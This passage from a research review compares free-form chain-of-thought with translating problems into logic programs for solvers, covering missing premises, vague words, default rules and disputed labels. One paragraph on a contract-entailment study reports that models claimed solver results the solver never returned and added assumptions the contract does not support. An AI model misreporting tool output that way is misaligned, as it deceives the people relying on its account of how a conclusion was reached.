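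However, a model given the whole text may still fail to use it. Xu and colleagues found that accuracy falls quickly on very long inputs, so a weaker model that reads in parts can beat GPT-4o reading everything at once. *Narrative World Model* (2026) reports a similar problem with Claude Opus 4.8 on 176 multi-hop questions about serialized fiction. The model answered every question correctly when given only the relevant chapters, but did far worse when given all the earlier chapters, typically about 80,000 tokens. It did no better with all those chapters than with a selection one-seventh as long.

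A compromise is to read in parts but keep a shared memory, as the system in *ComoRAG* (2025) does over repeated searches of a novel. It improved most on questions about the plot, such as where a character chooses to live at the end, with a 16% gain in accuracy over the strongest alternatives on one multiple-choice test. Like the other experiments on stories, this one varied the text available to the model but not whether it could see the original question, so the accuracy lost by isolating subquestions on stories remains unmeasured.

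## Background knowledge that the question leaves unstated

Writers leave out facts that they expect every reader to know. When the answer depends on such an unstated premise, passing information carefully from step to step can't help, because none of the passages contains the premise. Free-form reasoning can use the premise without mentioning it, but a solver can use only what the program contains.

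### Harry and *Walden*

Cheng and colleagues give a two-sentence example: "When a person reads a book, that person gains knowledge. Harry read *Walden*." The question is whether Harry gains knowledge. In first-order logic, this becomes:

```
∀x ∀y (Person(x) ∧ Book(y) ∧ Reads(x, y) → Gains(x, knowledge))
Reads(harry, walden)

Question: Gains(harry, knowledge)
```

The first line means that for any x and y, if x is a person, y is a book and x reads y, then x gains knowledge. The solver answers "true" only if the conclusion holds in every situation that fits the premises. These two premises also fit situations in which Harry is a robot or *Walden* is a magazine, and the rule covers neither, so the solver answers "unknown".

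Adding Person(harry) rules out the robot, but *Walden* could still be a magazine, so the answer stays "unknown". Once Book(walden) is there too, the rule applies to Harry and *Walden*:

```
Person(harry) ∧ Book(walden) ∧ Reads(harry, walden) → Gains(harry, knowledge)
```

All three conditions now hold, and the solver returns "true". A Datalog program treats missing facts as false, so it would have returned "no" until it had both premises.

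The example comes from FOLIO. *LINC* (Olausson, Gu and colleagues, 2023) reports it among the errors of a pipeline in which GPT-4 writes the formulas and the theorem prover Prover9 solves them. In FOLIO's version, Harry read "the book" *Walden*, so only one of the two premises was unstated. GPT-4 left the other, that *Walden* is a book, out of the formulas. The solver's output doesn't distinguish an unstated premise from an omitted one, but a more careful translation would fix only the omission.

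### Lost premises on FOLIO

Olausson and colleagues gave LINC and chain-of-thought ten attempts per question and took a majority vote. On 182 FOLIO questions, GPT-4 scored 75.3% with chain-of-thought and 72.5% with LINC, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On ProofWriter, where the text states everything a proof needs, LINC scored 98.3%, 26 points higher than chain-of-thought.

Some of LINC's errors on FOLIO involved unstated premises. One problem has rules about animals that bark, jump or have legs and a question about KiKi, but it never states that KiKi is an animal. In other cases, information in the text was lost in translation to formulas. For example, GPT-4 turned "Nazi German politician" into a single predicate, so the prover couldn't conclude that the man was German. About 13% of GPT-4's translations had syntax errors, while outright mistranslations were rare. The paper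 doesn't report how many wrong answers each fault caused, so the share due to unstated premises is unknown.

When a premise is missing, the prover usually answers "uncertain". LINC gave this answer on 57% of the questions, compared with 41% for chain-of-thought. When LINC answered "true" or "false", it was right 93% of the time, compared with 81% for chain-of-thought. But of the questions whose correct answer was "true" or "false", LINC got only 60% right, compared with 75% for chain-of-thought.

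The gap on those questions is therefore 15 points, compared with about 3 overall. LINC recovered most of the loss on questions whose correct answer was "uncertain". The published percentages imply that these were about 36% of all questions, and that LINC got roughly 94% of them right, versus 76% for chain-of-thought. A yes/no dataset such as StrategyQA has no such questions.

Chain-of-thought tended to make the opposite mistake and conclude too much. In one problem, international students with an F1 visa must apply for a certain permission if they want to work, and Mike, an international student, must apply for it. GPT-4 concluded that Mike has an F1 visa, although students with another visa might need the same permission. Of the 74 questions that at least one method got wrong, both methods missed only 21, and Olausson and colleagues judged 16 of those to be ambiguous or faulty.

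### Little to search or much to search

The gap can be far larger when the text is less like a logic exercise. In *When Do Symbolic Solvers Enhance Reasoning in Large Language Models?* (He and Wang, 2025), GPT-4o either reasoned in free form or wrote a program in Python or Prolog, a logic language related to Datalog. If a program had a syntax error, the model received the error message and could try again, up to ten times. The table shows the results for prompts without an example program.

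| Task | Chain-of-thought | Prolog | Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| EntailmentBank, Task 2 | 81.8% | 27.4% | Not tested |
| GSM8K | 94.6% | 85.8% | 87.7% |
| GSM-Reversed | 90.3% | 76.2% | 87.6% |
| GSM-Hard | 69.1% | 71.3% | 75.7% |
| Zebra puzzles | 28.2% | 28.9% | 38.1% |

GSM-Reversed gives the answer to a GSM8K problem and asks for one of the original numbers. GSM-Hard replaces a number in the original problem with a larger one, of up to seven digits. This makes the arithmetic harder but requires no more unstated background knowledge, and the programs did better on this dataset.

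In a Zebra puzzle, the model uses clues to work out who lives in which house and what each person eats, drinks or does for a living. The clues are explicit, but four houses with four features each allow (4!)⁴ = 331,776 arrangements. A solver can try a value, go back when it conflicts with a clue, and try another. GPT-4o solved 12.5% of the puzzles of this size with chain-of-thought and 75% by writing Python after seeing one example program. On most of the largest puzzles, however, the Prolog programs ran out of memory and scored zero.

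EntailmentBank is the reverse, with short proofs that depend on a lot of implicit knowledge. One question asks which measurement is best expressed in light-years. The 25 supplied sentences include the facts that light-years measure distance and that stars are light-years apart. With chain-of-thought, GPT-4o combined these facts and answered "the distance between stars". The Prolog program it wrote included all 25 sentences as facts, but its rule for the answer required a measure of how far an object moves, which only "distance moved" and "distance travelled" satisfy. The program needed a rule that if two things are light-years apart, then light-years are a suitable unit for the distance between them. People don't state this rule because it is part of knowing what "apart" means.

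The constraint probably doesn't account for the whole 54-point gap on EntailmentBank. He and Wang gave GPT-4o no example program for this task, and on Zebra puzzles a single example raised the average score from 28.9% to 58.8% in Prolog and from 38.1% to 71.7% in Python. Without an example, GPT-4o often did part of the reasoning itself while writing the program. In one GSM-Reversed problem, three girls have $400 between them, and the amounts by which two of them exceed the first add up to $100. GPT-4o did the algebra without code and wrote a formula that subtracted $75 instead of $100.

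If an example program helped as much on EntailmentBank as it did on Zebra puzzles in Prolog, the score would rise to about 57%, still 24 points below chain-of-thought, but there is no particular reason to expect the same gain. Programs that never ran may also explain part of the gap, but He and Wang give retry counts only for GSM-Hard and the Zebra puzzles.

He and Wang conclude that solvers help only when a problem leaves little implicit and requires a lot of search. Their results fit this conclusion, but the strength of the model matters too. CodeLlama, a 13-billion-parameter model for writing Python, scored 22.1% on GSM8K with chain-of-thought and 38.9% when it wrote Python after seeing an example. The tasks also differ in many ways besides how much they leave implicit. A more direct test would use the same problems and change only whether the text states a premise.

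### What a contract allows a reader to assume

It can be hard to tell whether a premise is missing. Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Know Your Limits*, using clauses from real nondisclosure agreements. Their source dataset labels a statement as entailed, contradicted or neutral according to how people interpret the contract. They relabelled 400 examples by strict logic, which moved 71 from "entailed" to "neutral" and only 14 from "neutral" to "entailed".

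One clause lets the recipient use confidential information only for the purpose for which the other party disclosed it. To conclude that the recipient may use the information only for purposes stated in the agreement, a reader must assume that the agreement states the purpose of the disclosure. Many readers would make this assumption. Two annotators with training in formal reasoning disagreed on 19% of the labels, mostly over whether a statement was entailed or neutral.

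Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 63.1% when it classified the statements directly and 74.5% when it translated them into formulas for the solver Z3. Four other models scored 6 to 23 points lower with the solver than with direct classification, partly because 6% to 29% of their programs were still invalid after three rounds of repair.

The strict labels helped the solver. When Claude classified directly, it marked a neutral statement as entailed in 20.3% of all cases, compared with 3.9% for the solver. Some of those answers would presumably have been correct under the original labels. The size of the accuracy gap, and even which method is more accurate, therefore depends on how much background knowledge the labelers allow a reader to assume.

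### Searching for the missing premise

Cotnareanu, Chetelat and colleagues (2026), in *A Balanced Neuro-Symbolic Approach for Commonsense Abductive Logic*, describe ARGOS, a system that uses a solver's output to guide a search for missing premises. It starts with the premises P, a true-or-false query Q and an empty set C of commonsense rules, then repeats these steps:

1. The solver checks whether P and C together prove Q or its negation. If they do, ARGOS returns that answer. If not, the solver lists every simple fact that it can already establish, which is known as the backbone.
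2. The language model answers the query five times with chain-of-thought, using P and C. If the votes for one answer, weighted by confidence, pass a threshold, ARGOS returns it. The threshold starts at 100% and drops by 10 points each round.
3. Otherwise, ARGOS takes one or two facts from the backbone and asks the model what they imply. It starts with facts about the people or things that come up most often.
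4. The model scores the resulting rule for whether it is common sense and whether it is relevant. If both scores are above 0.3, the rule joins C and the next round begins. If no rule passes, ARGOS returns the majority answer from step 2.

The backbone is useful because a rule whose conditions already hold gives the solver a new fact immediately. Cotnareanu and colleagues illustrate this with a passage about the arctic fox, whose coat turns white in winter. The query is whether the coat turns white because white absorbs the sun and is warmer. The model first proposes the rule that if the fox turns white, it reflects the sun. The second rule is that if the fox reflects the sun, it doesn't absorb it, and the third is that white therefore doesn't absorb the sun. This contradicts the query, so the solver returns "false".

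The researchers altered existing datasets so that the premises alone didn't settle the answer. In FOLIO, for example, annotators replaced phrases such as "NBA player" with "pro basketball player", so that a proof needed a rule linking the two. For CLUTRR, they withheld the rules of family relationships. They also removed problems whose translation into formulas had failed, so when a solver couldn't answer, the cause was a missing premise. The table shows results with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. CosmosQA and QuAIL are reading comprehension tests.

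| Dataset | Chain-of-thought | Vote over 20 chains | Solver without added rules | ARGOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOLIO, altered | 68% | 71% | 43% | 81% |
| CLUTRR, no family rules | 68% | 69% | 50% | 76% |
| PrOntoQA, rules removed | 90% | 95% | 50% | 97% |
| CosmosQA | 76% | 81% | 35% | 83% |
| QuAIL | 65% | 68% | 53% | 82% |

ARGOS used 18.4 chains of thought per problem on average, so the vote over 20 chains is the fairer comparison. ARGOS beat voting by 10 points on FOLIO, 7 on CLUTRR and 14 on QuAIL. With the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, it led by 3, 9 and 5 points respectively. ARGOS needs access to the model's word probabilities, so the researchers tested only open models, all now old. It isn't clear whether the strongest current models would gain anything from it.

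The solver scored near 50% when premises were missing, because the pipeline couldn't add them. The researchers chose or altered the problems to ensure that premises were missing, so the scores don't measure how often this happens in practice.

Much of ARGOS's accuracy also depends on the chain-of-thought votes. When only the solver could decide the answer, with up to 100 proposed rules, ARGOS scored 72% on CLUTRR, slightly above voting. On FOLIO, which has more varied language, it scored 59%, 12 points below voting. Letting the model supply premises is therefore not enough for the solver to match voting on ordinary prose.

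Cotnareanu and colleagues also hand-checked the reasoning behind correct FOLIO answers from the smaller Llama model. They judged it sound in 85% of cases for ARGOS and 72% for chain-of-thought. Combined with the accuracy scores, this suggests that ARGOS answered about 69% of all problems correctly and with sound reasoning, compared with 49% for a single chain of thought.

The two checks weren't quite the same, however. When the solver had decided the answer, the researchers checked only that none of the added rules was wrong, since the solver's own steps are reliable. When a vote had decided it, they read one of the chains. Even if they checked every correct answer, the 13-point difference is only about twice its standard error, because the dataset has just 108 problems.

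### What a proof is worth when the model supplies the premises

As with the pear's density in the Datalog example, the solver can't check whether a premise supplied by the model is true. Logic alone also puts almost no limit on which premises the model can add. Feng and Hunter (2026), in *Making Implicit Premises Explicit in Logical Understanding of Enthymemes*, study enthymemes, which are arguments with unstated parts. Their simplest example argues from "the weather report predicts rain" (r) to "you should take an umbrella" (u). The conclusion doesn't follow from r alone. Adding the premise r → u makes the argument valid, but adding r → ¬u instead would give an equally valid argument that you shouldn't take an umbrella.

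Language models can easily write premises for either side. To create test data, Feng and Hunter prompted DeepSeek v3.2 to write one line of reasoning from a premise to a claim, and another from the same premise to a neutral or opposite claim. *Identifying Implicit Premises for Logical Reconstruction of Argument Graphs* (2026) uses a similar pipeline, in which the model is told whether the claim follows before it writes the missing steps. This is reasonable for reconstructing an argument somebody has already made, but if a model writes a premise to fit a known answer, the proof is not evidence for that answer.

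ARGOS reduces this risk because its prompts for writing and scoring rules don't include the query. Cotnareanu and colleagues also prove that the answer can't depend on which rules the search finds, as long as P is consistent with the whole body of common sense from which the rules come. If one set of rules, C₁, proved Q and another, C₂, proved its negation, then P, C₁ and C₂ together would be contradictory, which this condition rules out.

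The condition is hard to meet, because ARGOS counts a rule as common sense if a language model rates it as true without any context. In a hand check of 50 proposed rules, this filter made the right decision on 76% of them. The risk of accepting a false rule is higher when a proof needs several rules, such as the three in the fox example. Many everyday rules also have exceptions, so a rule that is sensible in general can be false in a particular case.

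One FOLIO problem that ARGOS had trouble with states that Fido is either a Bengal tiger or a cat, that tigers are cats and that no cats are dogs. Without that context, the model would say that Fido is a dog, because Fido is a typical dog's name. Adding that claim would make the premises contradictory, and in classical logic everything would then follow from them, including both Q and its negation.

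The solver still provides a complete list of assumptions, so a reader who checks the translation and every added rule has checked everything the conclusion depends on. *Safin-1.5* (2026) gives an example in which this list is short. In its version of the Harry example, the question is whether Harry is "smarter than before", but the premises establish only that he is smarter. A language model judges whether being smarter implies being "smarter than before", and the solver handles everything else, so a reader who doubts the answer has only one judgment by the model to examine.

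This benefit disappears if the solver never runs. In one of their contract tests, Wang and colleagues asked models to write formulas and then classify each statement by running the solver on them. The models often reported "entailed" or "contradicted" as if the solver had returned it, when running the solver gave "neutral". The rate ranged from 15.3% for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B to 52.5% for Qwen2.5. Models also added assumptions with no basis in the contract. Given a clause that required each party to return materials on request, one model added rules about permissions and about obligations that outlast the agreement.

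Noticing that something is missing may be easier than choosing what to add. *Large Language Model for OWL Proofs* (2026) tested OpenAI's o4-mini on logical statements from a medical vocabulary, with one to four necessary premises removed. The model's F1 score for detecting incomplete sets was about 0.93, where 1 would mean no missed cases and no false alarms. Wang and colleagues suggest having the solver find the smallest set of assumptions that would turn "neutral" into a definite answer, and letting a lawyer decide whether the contract supports them. They haven't yet tested whether lawyers would agree on which assumptions to accept.

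## Vague predicates and conclusions that hold only by default

Adding a missing premise helps only when there is a definite fact to add. Some questions depend on a word such as "popular", and no further fact determines exactly where popularity begins. Others depend on a rule such as "birds fly", which has more exceptions than anyone could list. Such words and rules are hard to put into a program, although people reason with them all the time.

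### Words with no exact cut-off

The sorites paradox comes from ancient Greece. A million grains of sand make a heap, and taking one grain away from a heap always seems to leave a heap. But repeating that step 999,999 times leads to the conclusion that a single grain is a heap. *An observer-based approach to the sorites paradox* (2026) describes this as a failure of mathematical induction. Any nonempty set of whole numbers has a smallest member, yet no number seems to be the smallest that makes a heap.

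*A Factorized Probabilistic Model of the Semantics of Vague Temporal Adverbials* (2025) outlines several theories of vague words. On the epistemic theory, a vague word has a precise boundary that nobody knows. Supervaluationists count a statement as true only if it is true on every acceptable way of making the word precise. Neither theory provides a numerical boundary that a programmer could use.

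Open texture is a related problem. The philosopher Friedrich Waismann described it in the 1940s, using the example of gold, in a passage quoted in Zeifert's *Rethinking Hart*. People define gold well enough to tell it from other metals, but not for circumstances that nobody has imagined. "Mother" was a clear enough word until one woman could provide the egg, another carry the child and a third raise it. Borderline cases of "heap" are easy to predict, but cases of open texture "typically come out of the blue" (Shapiro 2025). The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart later applied the term to legal rules.

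### Is the Illuminati card game still popular?

Geva and colleagues tried to keep questions without a definite answer out of StrategyQA, but this one is in the dataset. *Making Reasoning Matter* (Paul, West and colleagues, 2024) reproduces it with its supporting facts, which are that the original game came out in 1982, a collectible version with only one set followed in 1995, and the latest edition of the base game dates from 2007. The dataset's answer is "no".

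None of these facts measures popularity, so a program needs a rule that connects them to it. One option is to count a game as popular if it has had a new edition in the past ten years. StrategyQA appeared in 2021, so the program could be:

```
Latest_edition("Illuminati", 2007).
Answer() :- Latest_edition("Illuminati", y), 2021 - y <= 10.
```

The latest edition was 14 years old, so the answer is "no". If the model sets the limit at 15 years instead of 10, the answer becomes "yes". Only limits below 14 years give the dataset's answer, but nothing in the question or the facts favours them over longer ones. With a 15-year limit, the answer would also change back to "no" in 2023, even if just as many people were playing.

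Like the limit, the comparison group is an arbitrary choice. Illuminati was probably not popular compared with all the games on sale in 2021, but it may have been compared with other card games from 1982, since few of them can have had a new edition 25 years later. The word "edition" has open texture too. If fans released a free version to print at home, the rule wouldn't settle whether it counts as an edition.

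Even with a perfect definition of "popular", the conclusion would be uncertain. Games that go years without a new edition usually lose players, but chess doesn't need new editions.

Paul and colleagues show how two small models handled the question. One wrote only that the game came out in the 1980s and answered "yes". The other, part of their own system, added that the game was discontinued in the 1990s and answered "no". The second answer matches the dataset, but the added claim is hard to reconcile with a 2007 edition.

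### Rules with exceptions that nobody can list

John McCarthy's 1980 paper *Circumscription* discusses what he called the qualification problem. His main example is the puzzle *Missionaries and Cannibals*, in which three missionaries and three cannibals have to cross a river in a rowboat that seats two, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. The puzzle doesn't mention whether the boat leaks or has oars, and a complete list of the conditions for using a rowboat would be impractically long. People simply assume that the boat works unless they have reason to think otherwise. McCarthy describes such conclusions as conjectures that the known facts include all the relevant ones.

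Ordinary logic has no room for such conjectures because it is monotonic, meaning that new premises never cancel an old conclusion. If Γ and Δ are sets of sentences and φ is a conclusion, then

if Γ proves φ, then Γ ∪ Δ also proves φ

A default inference breaks this rule. From "birds fly" and "Tweety is a bird", it is reasonable to conclude that Tweety flies, but not after learning that Tweety is a penguin. Here are three ways to write "birds fly":

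```
No exceptions:      ∀x (Bird(x) → Flies(x))
Listed exceptions:  ∀x (Bird(x) ∧ ¬Penguin(x) ∧ ¬Ostrich(x) → Flies(x))
Default:            ∀x (Bird(x) ∧ ¬Abnormal(x) → Flies(x))
```

The default version includes an instruction to assume that as few things as possible are abnormal. McCarthy (1984) developed this device in *Applications of Circumscription to Formalizing Common Sense Knowledge*. The table shows what follows if the premises also include the rule that penguins don't fly.

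| Version | Tweety is a bird | Tweety is a bird and a penguin |
|---|---|---|
| No exceptions | Tweety flies | Contradiction |
| Listed exceptions | Unknown, as Tweety might be a penguin or an ostrich | Tweety doesn't fly |
| Default | Tweety flies | Tweety doesn't fly |

Listing exceptions makes the rule safer but nearly useless, because the solver has to rule out every one of them before it can conclude anything. The default version avoids this problem but still needs some way to recognise exceptions. If Tweety has a broken wing, the solver will conclude that Tweety flies unless the program includes a rule that birds with broken wings can't fly.

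### Why translation suffers more than decomposition

In factored decomposition, a subquestion can keep a vague word such as "popular". The model might ask whether a card game last published in 2007 is still popular in 2021, and answer "probably only with a small group of fans". In the final step, the model sees that answer with its hedges and can weigh it against the original question. In formal translation, the model has to turn the same judgment into true, false or a number while it writes the program, and it can't reconsider that choice in a later step. He and Wang report a similar difficulty with statements about what is possible or necessary, which need carefully defined logic that GPT-4o may not write correctly.

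Decomposition can still lose the context that a vague word depends on. Whether a person 1.8 metres tall counts as "tall" depends on whether the original question was about jockeys or basketball players, and if a subquestion leaves this out, the model may apply the wrong standard. The experiments on factored decomposition don't include separate results for vague questions, so it isn't clear how often this happens.

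### Letting the model judge the vague parts

A program can also leave the vague word undefined and ask the language model about each case. In *Chain of Code* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2023), the model writes a program that may call undefined functions, such as `is_sarcastic`. Python runs the program line by line. When a line fails, the model receives the question, the earlier lines and the current values of the variables, and predicts the values after that line. Python continues from there.

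One example asks how many fruits there are among an orange, a violin, two peaches, an apple, a pepper and three plums. Python handles the loop and the addition, and the model decides what `is_fruit` returns for each object. The answer is 7, so the model didn't count the pepper. A botanist would have counted it and got 8. The predicate is still vague, but a reader can see exactly where the model made a judgment.

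Li and colleagues tested text-davinci-003, a GPT-3.5 model, on the 23 tasks of BIG-Bench Hard, which were chosen because language models found them difficult. In the "Python only" column, a question counts as wrong if Python can't run the whole program.

| Task | Average human rater | Chain-of-thought | Python only | Chain of Code | Gap between chain-of-thought and Chain of Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
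| All 23 tasks | 68% | 72% | 48% | 84% | −12 |
| 11 algorithmic tasks | 64% | 71% | 80% | 95% | −24 |
| 12 language tasks | 71% | 74% | 18% | 74% | 0 |
| Hyperbaton (adjective order) | 75% | 64% | 0% | 98% | −34 |
| Snarks (sarcasm) | 77% | 71% | 0% | 76% | −5 |
| Causal Judgement | 70% | 64% | 0% | 56% | 8 |
| Ruin Names (humorous edits of names) | 78% | 70% | 0% | 55% | 15 |

Requiring Python to run everything lowered accuracy on the language tasks by 56 points, and letting the model fill in the undefined functions recovered the full loss on average. This is strong evidence that much of the loss comes from requiring an exact definition for every word.

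However, Chain of Code ties with chain-of-thought on language tasks largely because of Hyperbaton. In this task, the program contains the standard order of English adjectives (opinion, size, age and so on), the model classifies each adjective, and Python checks the order. On the other language tasks, Chain of Code averages about 71% and chain-of-thought about 75%. Chain of Code scores lower on eight of the twelve.

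Its largest loss was on Ruin Names, where the model has to find the humorous edit of a name. Chain-of-thought scored 70% on this task and direct answering scored 76%, so writing out steps seems to have lowered accuracy, and writing them as code lowered it further. The task has 250 questions, so the 15-point gap is over three times its standard error. The 8-point gap on Causal Judgement is less certain, since that task has only 187 questions.

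Sarcasm and humour both lack exact definitions, yet the program helped slightly with sarcasm and hurt with humour, so a vague predicate alone does not predict a loss. A program may do less harm when the model can judge the parts of a task one at a time, as with the adjectives, and it is harder to see how a joke would divide into such parts.

Chain of Code's overall advantage over chain-of-thought shrank with a stronger model. With GPT-4 and three worked examples, Chain of Code scored 91% across all the tasks and chain-of-thought scored 88%. These models are now old, and the GPT-4 averages don't separate language tasks from the rest.

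### Replacing cut-offs with numbers

A defender of formal translation can reply that in many-valued logic, a statement can be partly true. *Predicate and Set Bundles in Multi-valued Logic* (2026) treats the sorites paradox this way, with "this is a heap" becoming gradually less true as the number of grains falls.

For the Illuminati question, suppose that popularity falls steadily from 1 to 0 over the 20 years after the latest edition:

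popularity = 1 − (years since latest edition) / 20 = 1 − 14/20 = 0.3

If "yes" requires a score of at least 0.5, the program answers "no". But if popularity takes 30 years to reach 0, the score is 0.53 and the program answers "yes". The gradual scale is more realistic than a single limit, but a yes/no question still needs a cut-off, so someone has to choose both the number of years and the cut-off instead of one limit.

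A supervaluationist approach is to run the program with every reasonable limit and give an answer only if all the runs agree. With limits from 5 to 10 years, they all give "no", but with limits from 5 to 20 years they disagree, so the output should be "unknown", which StrategyQA doesn't accept. The choice of range therefore matters as much as the choice of limit did. The model of the sorites paradox in *Vagueness and the Connectives* (2024) has a similar parameter, which sets how far apart the clear cases on either side must be. The paper acknowledges that the right value in a given context is itself vague.

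A numerical cutoff for a vague word may also work in one context and fail in another. A month ago is recent for a wedding but not for a meal. *A Factorized Probabilistic Model of the Semantics of Vague Temporal Adverbials* models words like "recently" relative to the type of event. A program that used one definition of "recent" for every question would often be wrong.

Probabilities also work poorly for rules such as "birds fly", because no single percentage separates the generalisations that people accept from those they reject. Kirkpatrick and Sterken (2025) explain in *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* why such rules can't always be read as claims about "most" of a group. "Canadians are right-handed" sounds false even though most Canadians are, while "ducks lay eggs" sounds true even though only some ducks do.

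Numbers can work well when a task is built on them. Sprague, Ye and colleagues (2023) tested this in *MuSR* with stories that GPT-4 had written from hidden facts. In the team allocation stories, a manager has to assign three people to two jobs. Each person has a hidden skill score of 0, 1 or 2 for each job, and each pair has a teamwork score. The story only hints at these scores through anecdotes. In the constrained pipeline, GPT-4 estimates the scores and writes a program that finds the assignment with the highest total.

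Sprague and colleagues also wrote murder mysteries. For these, the pipeline checks separately whether each suspect had the means, a motive and an opportunity, then picks the suspect who had the most of the three. The chain-of-thought prompt for both tasks contained the same strategy.

| Task and prompt | Chain-of-thought | Constrained pipeline | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team allocation | 68.4% | 77.2% | −8.8 |
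| Team allocation, with a worked example | 88.4% | 87.2% | 1.2 |
| Murder mysteries | 80.4% | 77.6% | 2.8 |
| Murder mysteries, with a worked example | 86.0% | 86.0% | 0.0 |

The program clearly helped with team allocation when GPT-4 had no example, even though skill and teamwork are vague, but the advantage disappeared when GPT-4 was given one example. The other gaps are too small to distinguish from chance with 250 questions per task.

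These stories are unusually favourable to a program. The researchers chose the scores before GPT-4 wrote the stories, and they required the best assignment to beat every other by at least 2 points, so a model that misjudges one person's skill by a point will usually still find the right team. In a real office, nobody has assigned the scores in advance, and two reasonable teams may be nearly tied.

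In a third MuSR task, the translation itself breaks down. The model must say where a character would look for an object that someone else may have moved. A symbolic system that tracks each character's beliefs scored 23.8%, about the same as guessing. The system used GPT-3.5, which scored 46.9% with chain-of-thought, while the stronger GPT-4 scored 60.9% with chain-of-thought. Sprague and colleagues attribute the symbolic system's low score mainly to its difficulty in identifying the key people and objects in natural prose, where one event can span several paragraphs.

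### Solvers that can withdraw a conclusion

Default inference has a more complete formal solution than vagueness does. Answer set programming is a logic language in which "not" means "cannot be derived". A programmer can write "birds fly unless they are penguins" like this:

```
flies(X) :- bird(X), not penguin(X).
```

Given only that Tweety is a bird, the solver concludes that Tweety flies. If the program later includes the fact that Tweety is a penguin, the solver no longer draws that conclusion.

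Ishay and Lee (2026), in *LLMs as ASP Programmers*, tested how much the choice of logic matters. They had five models answer questions unaided, write answer set programs, or write programs for a solver that uses monotonic logic. The models could revise their programs after seeing the solver's output. The five models were Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, o4-mini, and DeepSeek's R1 and V3. All except V3 reason at length before they answer.

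Two of the tests come from MultiLogicNMR, a set of problems with defaults, exceptions and conflicting rules. Suppose Quakers are normally pacifists, Republicans normally are not, and Nixon is both a Quaker and a Republican. One consistent set of conclusions includes that he is a pacifist, and another includes that he is not. In the "skeptical" test, a conclusion has to hold in every such set, so nothing follows about Nixon's pacifism. In the "credulous" test, it has to hold in at least one. BoardgameQA also has conflicting rules, but it specifies which rule takes priority. The table shows averages over the five models.

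| Test | Unaided | Monotonic solver | Answer set solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiLogicNMR, skeptical | 59.0% | 35.8% | 92.9% |
| MultiLogicNMR, credulous | 52.9% | 35.0% | 84.3% |
| BoardgameQA | 84.7% | 60.1% | 82.1% |

The accuracy gap on the skeptical test was 23 points with the monotonic solver and −34 with answer set programming. Most of the accuracy loss that seems to come from formal translation here therefore comes from using the wrong logic. The monotonic pipeline answered "unknown" on 94.5% of the skeptical problems, although that was correct for only about a third of them. This is the same failure as in the table about Tweety, where listing exceptions left the solver unable to conclude anything.

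The monotonic solver did better on large logic grid puzzles, at 72.2% against 56.2%, perhaps because the models had seen more code for it in training. Answer set programming gave no benefit on BoardgameQA. Ishay and Lee suggest that when a problem states the priorities explicitly, a model can learn to resolve the conflicts without a solver.

Free-form reasoning also has trouble with defaults. In *DERELAB* (2026), Sadhu, Shahad and Marino gave nine models a series of facts about made-up things such as a "Kitylu", so the models couldn't answer from memory. After each fact, the models judged whether a conclusion held and, in the tests of default rules, whether the new fact had strengthened or weakened it. Nearly all the models were more accurate on facts that supported their current belief than on facts that contradicted it. Several correctly judged that a fact weakened the conclusion but kept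 the conclusion anyway. GPT-5.1, without its reasoning mode, judged 64.3% of conclusions correctly on the easier default problems and 55.1% on the harder ones.

A default-logic solver doesn't make this mistake, because it recomputes every conclusion from the current facts. The correct answers in this benchmark come from an algorithm that traces paths through the rules, so a suitable solver given a perfect translation should score 100%.

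Writing out their reasoning can make models less accurate even on simple default inferences. Kirkpatrick and Sterken tested 28 models on 20 inference patterns, most of them a single step long. Among models that scored above 75% when answering immediately, chain-of-thought lowered accuracy by about 11% on average. Most models either treated "birds fly" as if it meant "all birds fly" or failed to distinguish a reasonable conclusion from a certain one.

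These results support default logic for problems that include their rules and exceptions, but they don't show that it works when the model has to supply both, as in the question about Illuminati. Ishay and Lee leave ambiguous and open-ended problems for future work.

### When people disagree about the answer

Part of a measured loss in accuracy may come from labels that reasonable people would dispute. Kirkpatrick and Sterken asked models whether it is reasonable to infer from "Adults have driving licenses" and "Mary doesn't have a driving license" that Mary isn't an adult. This pattern is standard in research on default logic, and GPT-4 accepted it, but many readers would hesitate. Another pattern is to infer that Fido, a three-legged dog, is hairy because dogs are hairy. Kirkpatrick and Sterken cite experiments in which people often resisted such inferences about individuals already known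 to be exceptions to another generalization. They scored the models against expert judgment instead, and their summary of results covers only the 15 patterns they consider uncontroversial.

People disagree much more on some datasets than on others. Two trained annotators disagreed on 19% of the contract labels described earlier. On MuSR, individual annotators averaged between 90% and 95% on the three tasks, while a majority vote of three annotators scored between 94% and 100%. Since voting removed most of the errors, Sprague and colleagues attribute many of them to inattention. On BIG-Bench Hard, the average human rater agreed with the official answer on 70% of Causal Judgement questions and 78% of Ruin Names questions, but the best rater scored 100% on both. The average scores can't separate disagreement from carelessness.

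Random labelling errors would make an accuracy gap look smaller than it is. Suppose that a share e of the labels on a yes/no task are wrong, and that these errors have nothing to do with either method. A method with true accuracy a then has a measured accuracy of

a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e = e + a(1 − 2e)

so the measured gap is the true gap multiplied by (1 − 2e). If 10% of the labels are wrong, a true gap of 10 points will look like 8.

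Labels that consistently lean in one direction, like the strict ones for the contracts, can instead create a gap or reverse it. Publishing every annotator's answer would let researchers measure the gap separately on questions where people agree and questions where they disagree.

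## Judgment tasks: scoring parts separately or weighing the whole

Judgment tasks, such as grading an essay, assessing an argument or deciding whether evidence supports a claim, require weighing considerations against each other. The criteria often contain vague words, but even with exact definitions, a grader would have to decide how much each flaw matters in light of the others. Most of the tests described so far involve little of this weighing. Even TruthfulQA, where factored decomposition lost about 3 points, has fixed correct answers.

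A constrained pipeline scores each part separately and then combines the scores by a fixed rule. It can go wrong if a scorer who sees only one part misjudges it, or if the rule combines correct scores badly.

### A ranking that no weights can reproduce

Suppose a teacher grades essays out of 10, taking off 2 points for clumsy writing and 2 for poor spelling. The teacher takes off nothing for an unsourced statistic mentioned only in passing, or for resting the whole argument on one well-sourced statistic. But an essay that rests its whole argument on an unsourced statistic loses 6 points.

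A pipeline checks for each flaw separately and subtracts a fixed number of points: 3 for an unsourced statistic, 3 for relying on one statistic, 2 for clumsy writing and 2 for poor spelling.

| Essay | Flaws | Teacher's grade | Pipeline's grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Unsourced statistic | 10 | 7 |
| B | Relies on one statistic | 10 | 7 |
| C | Clumsy writing | 8 | 8 |
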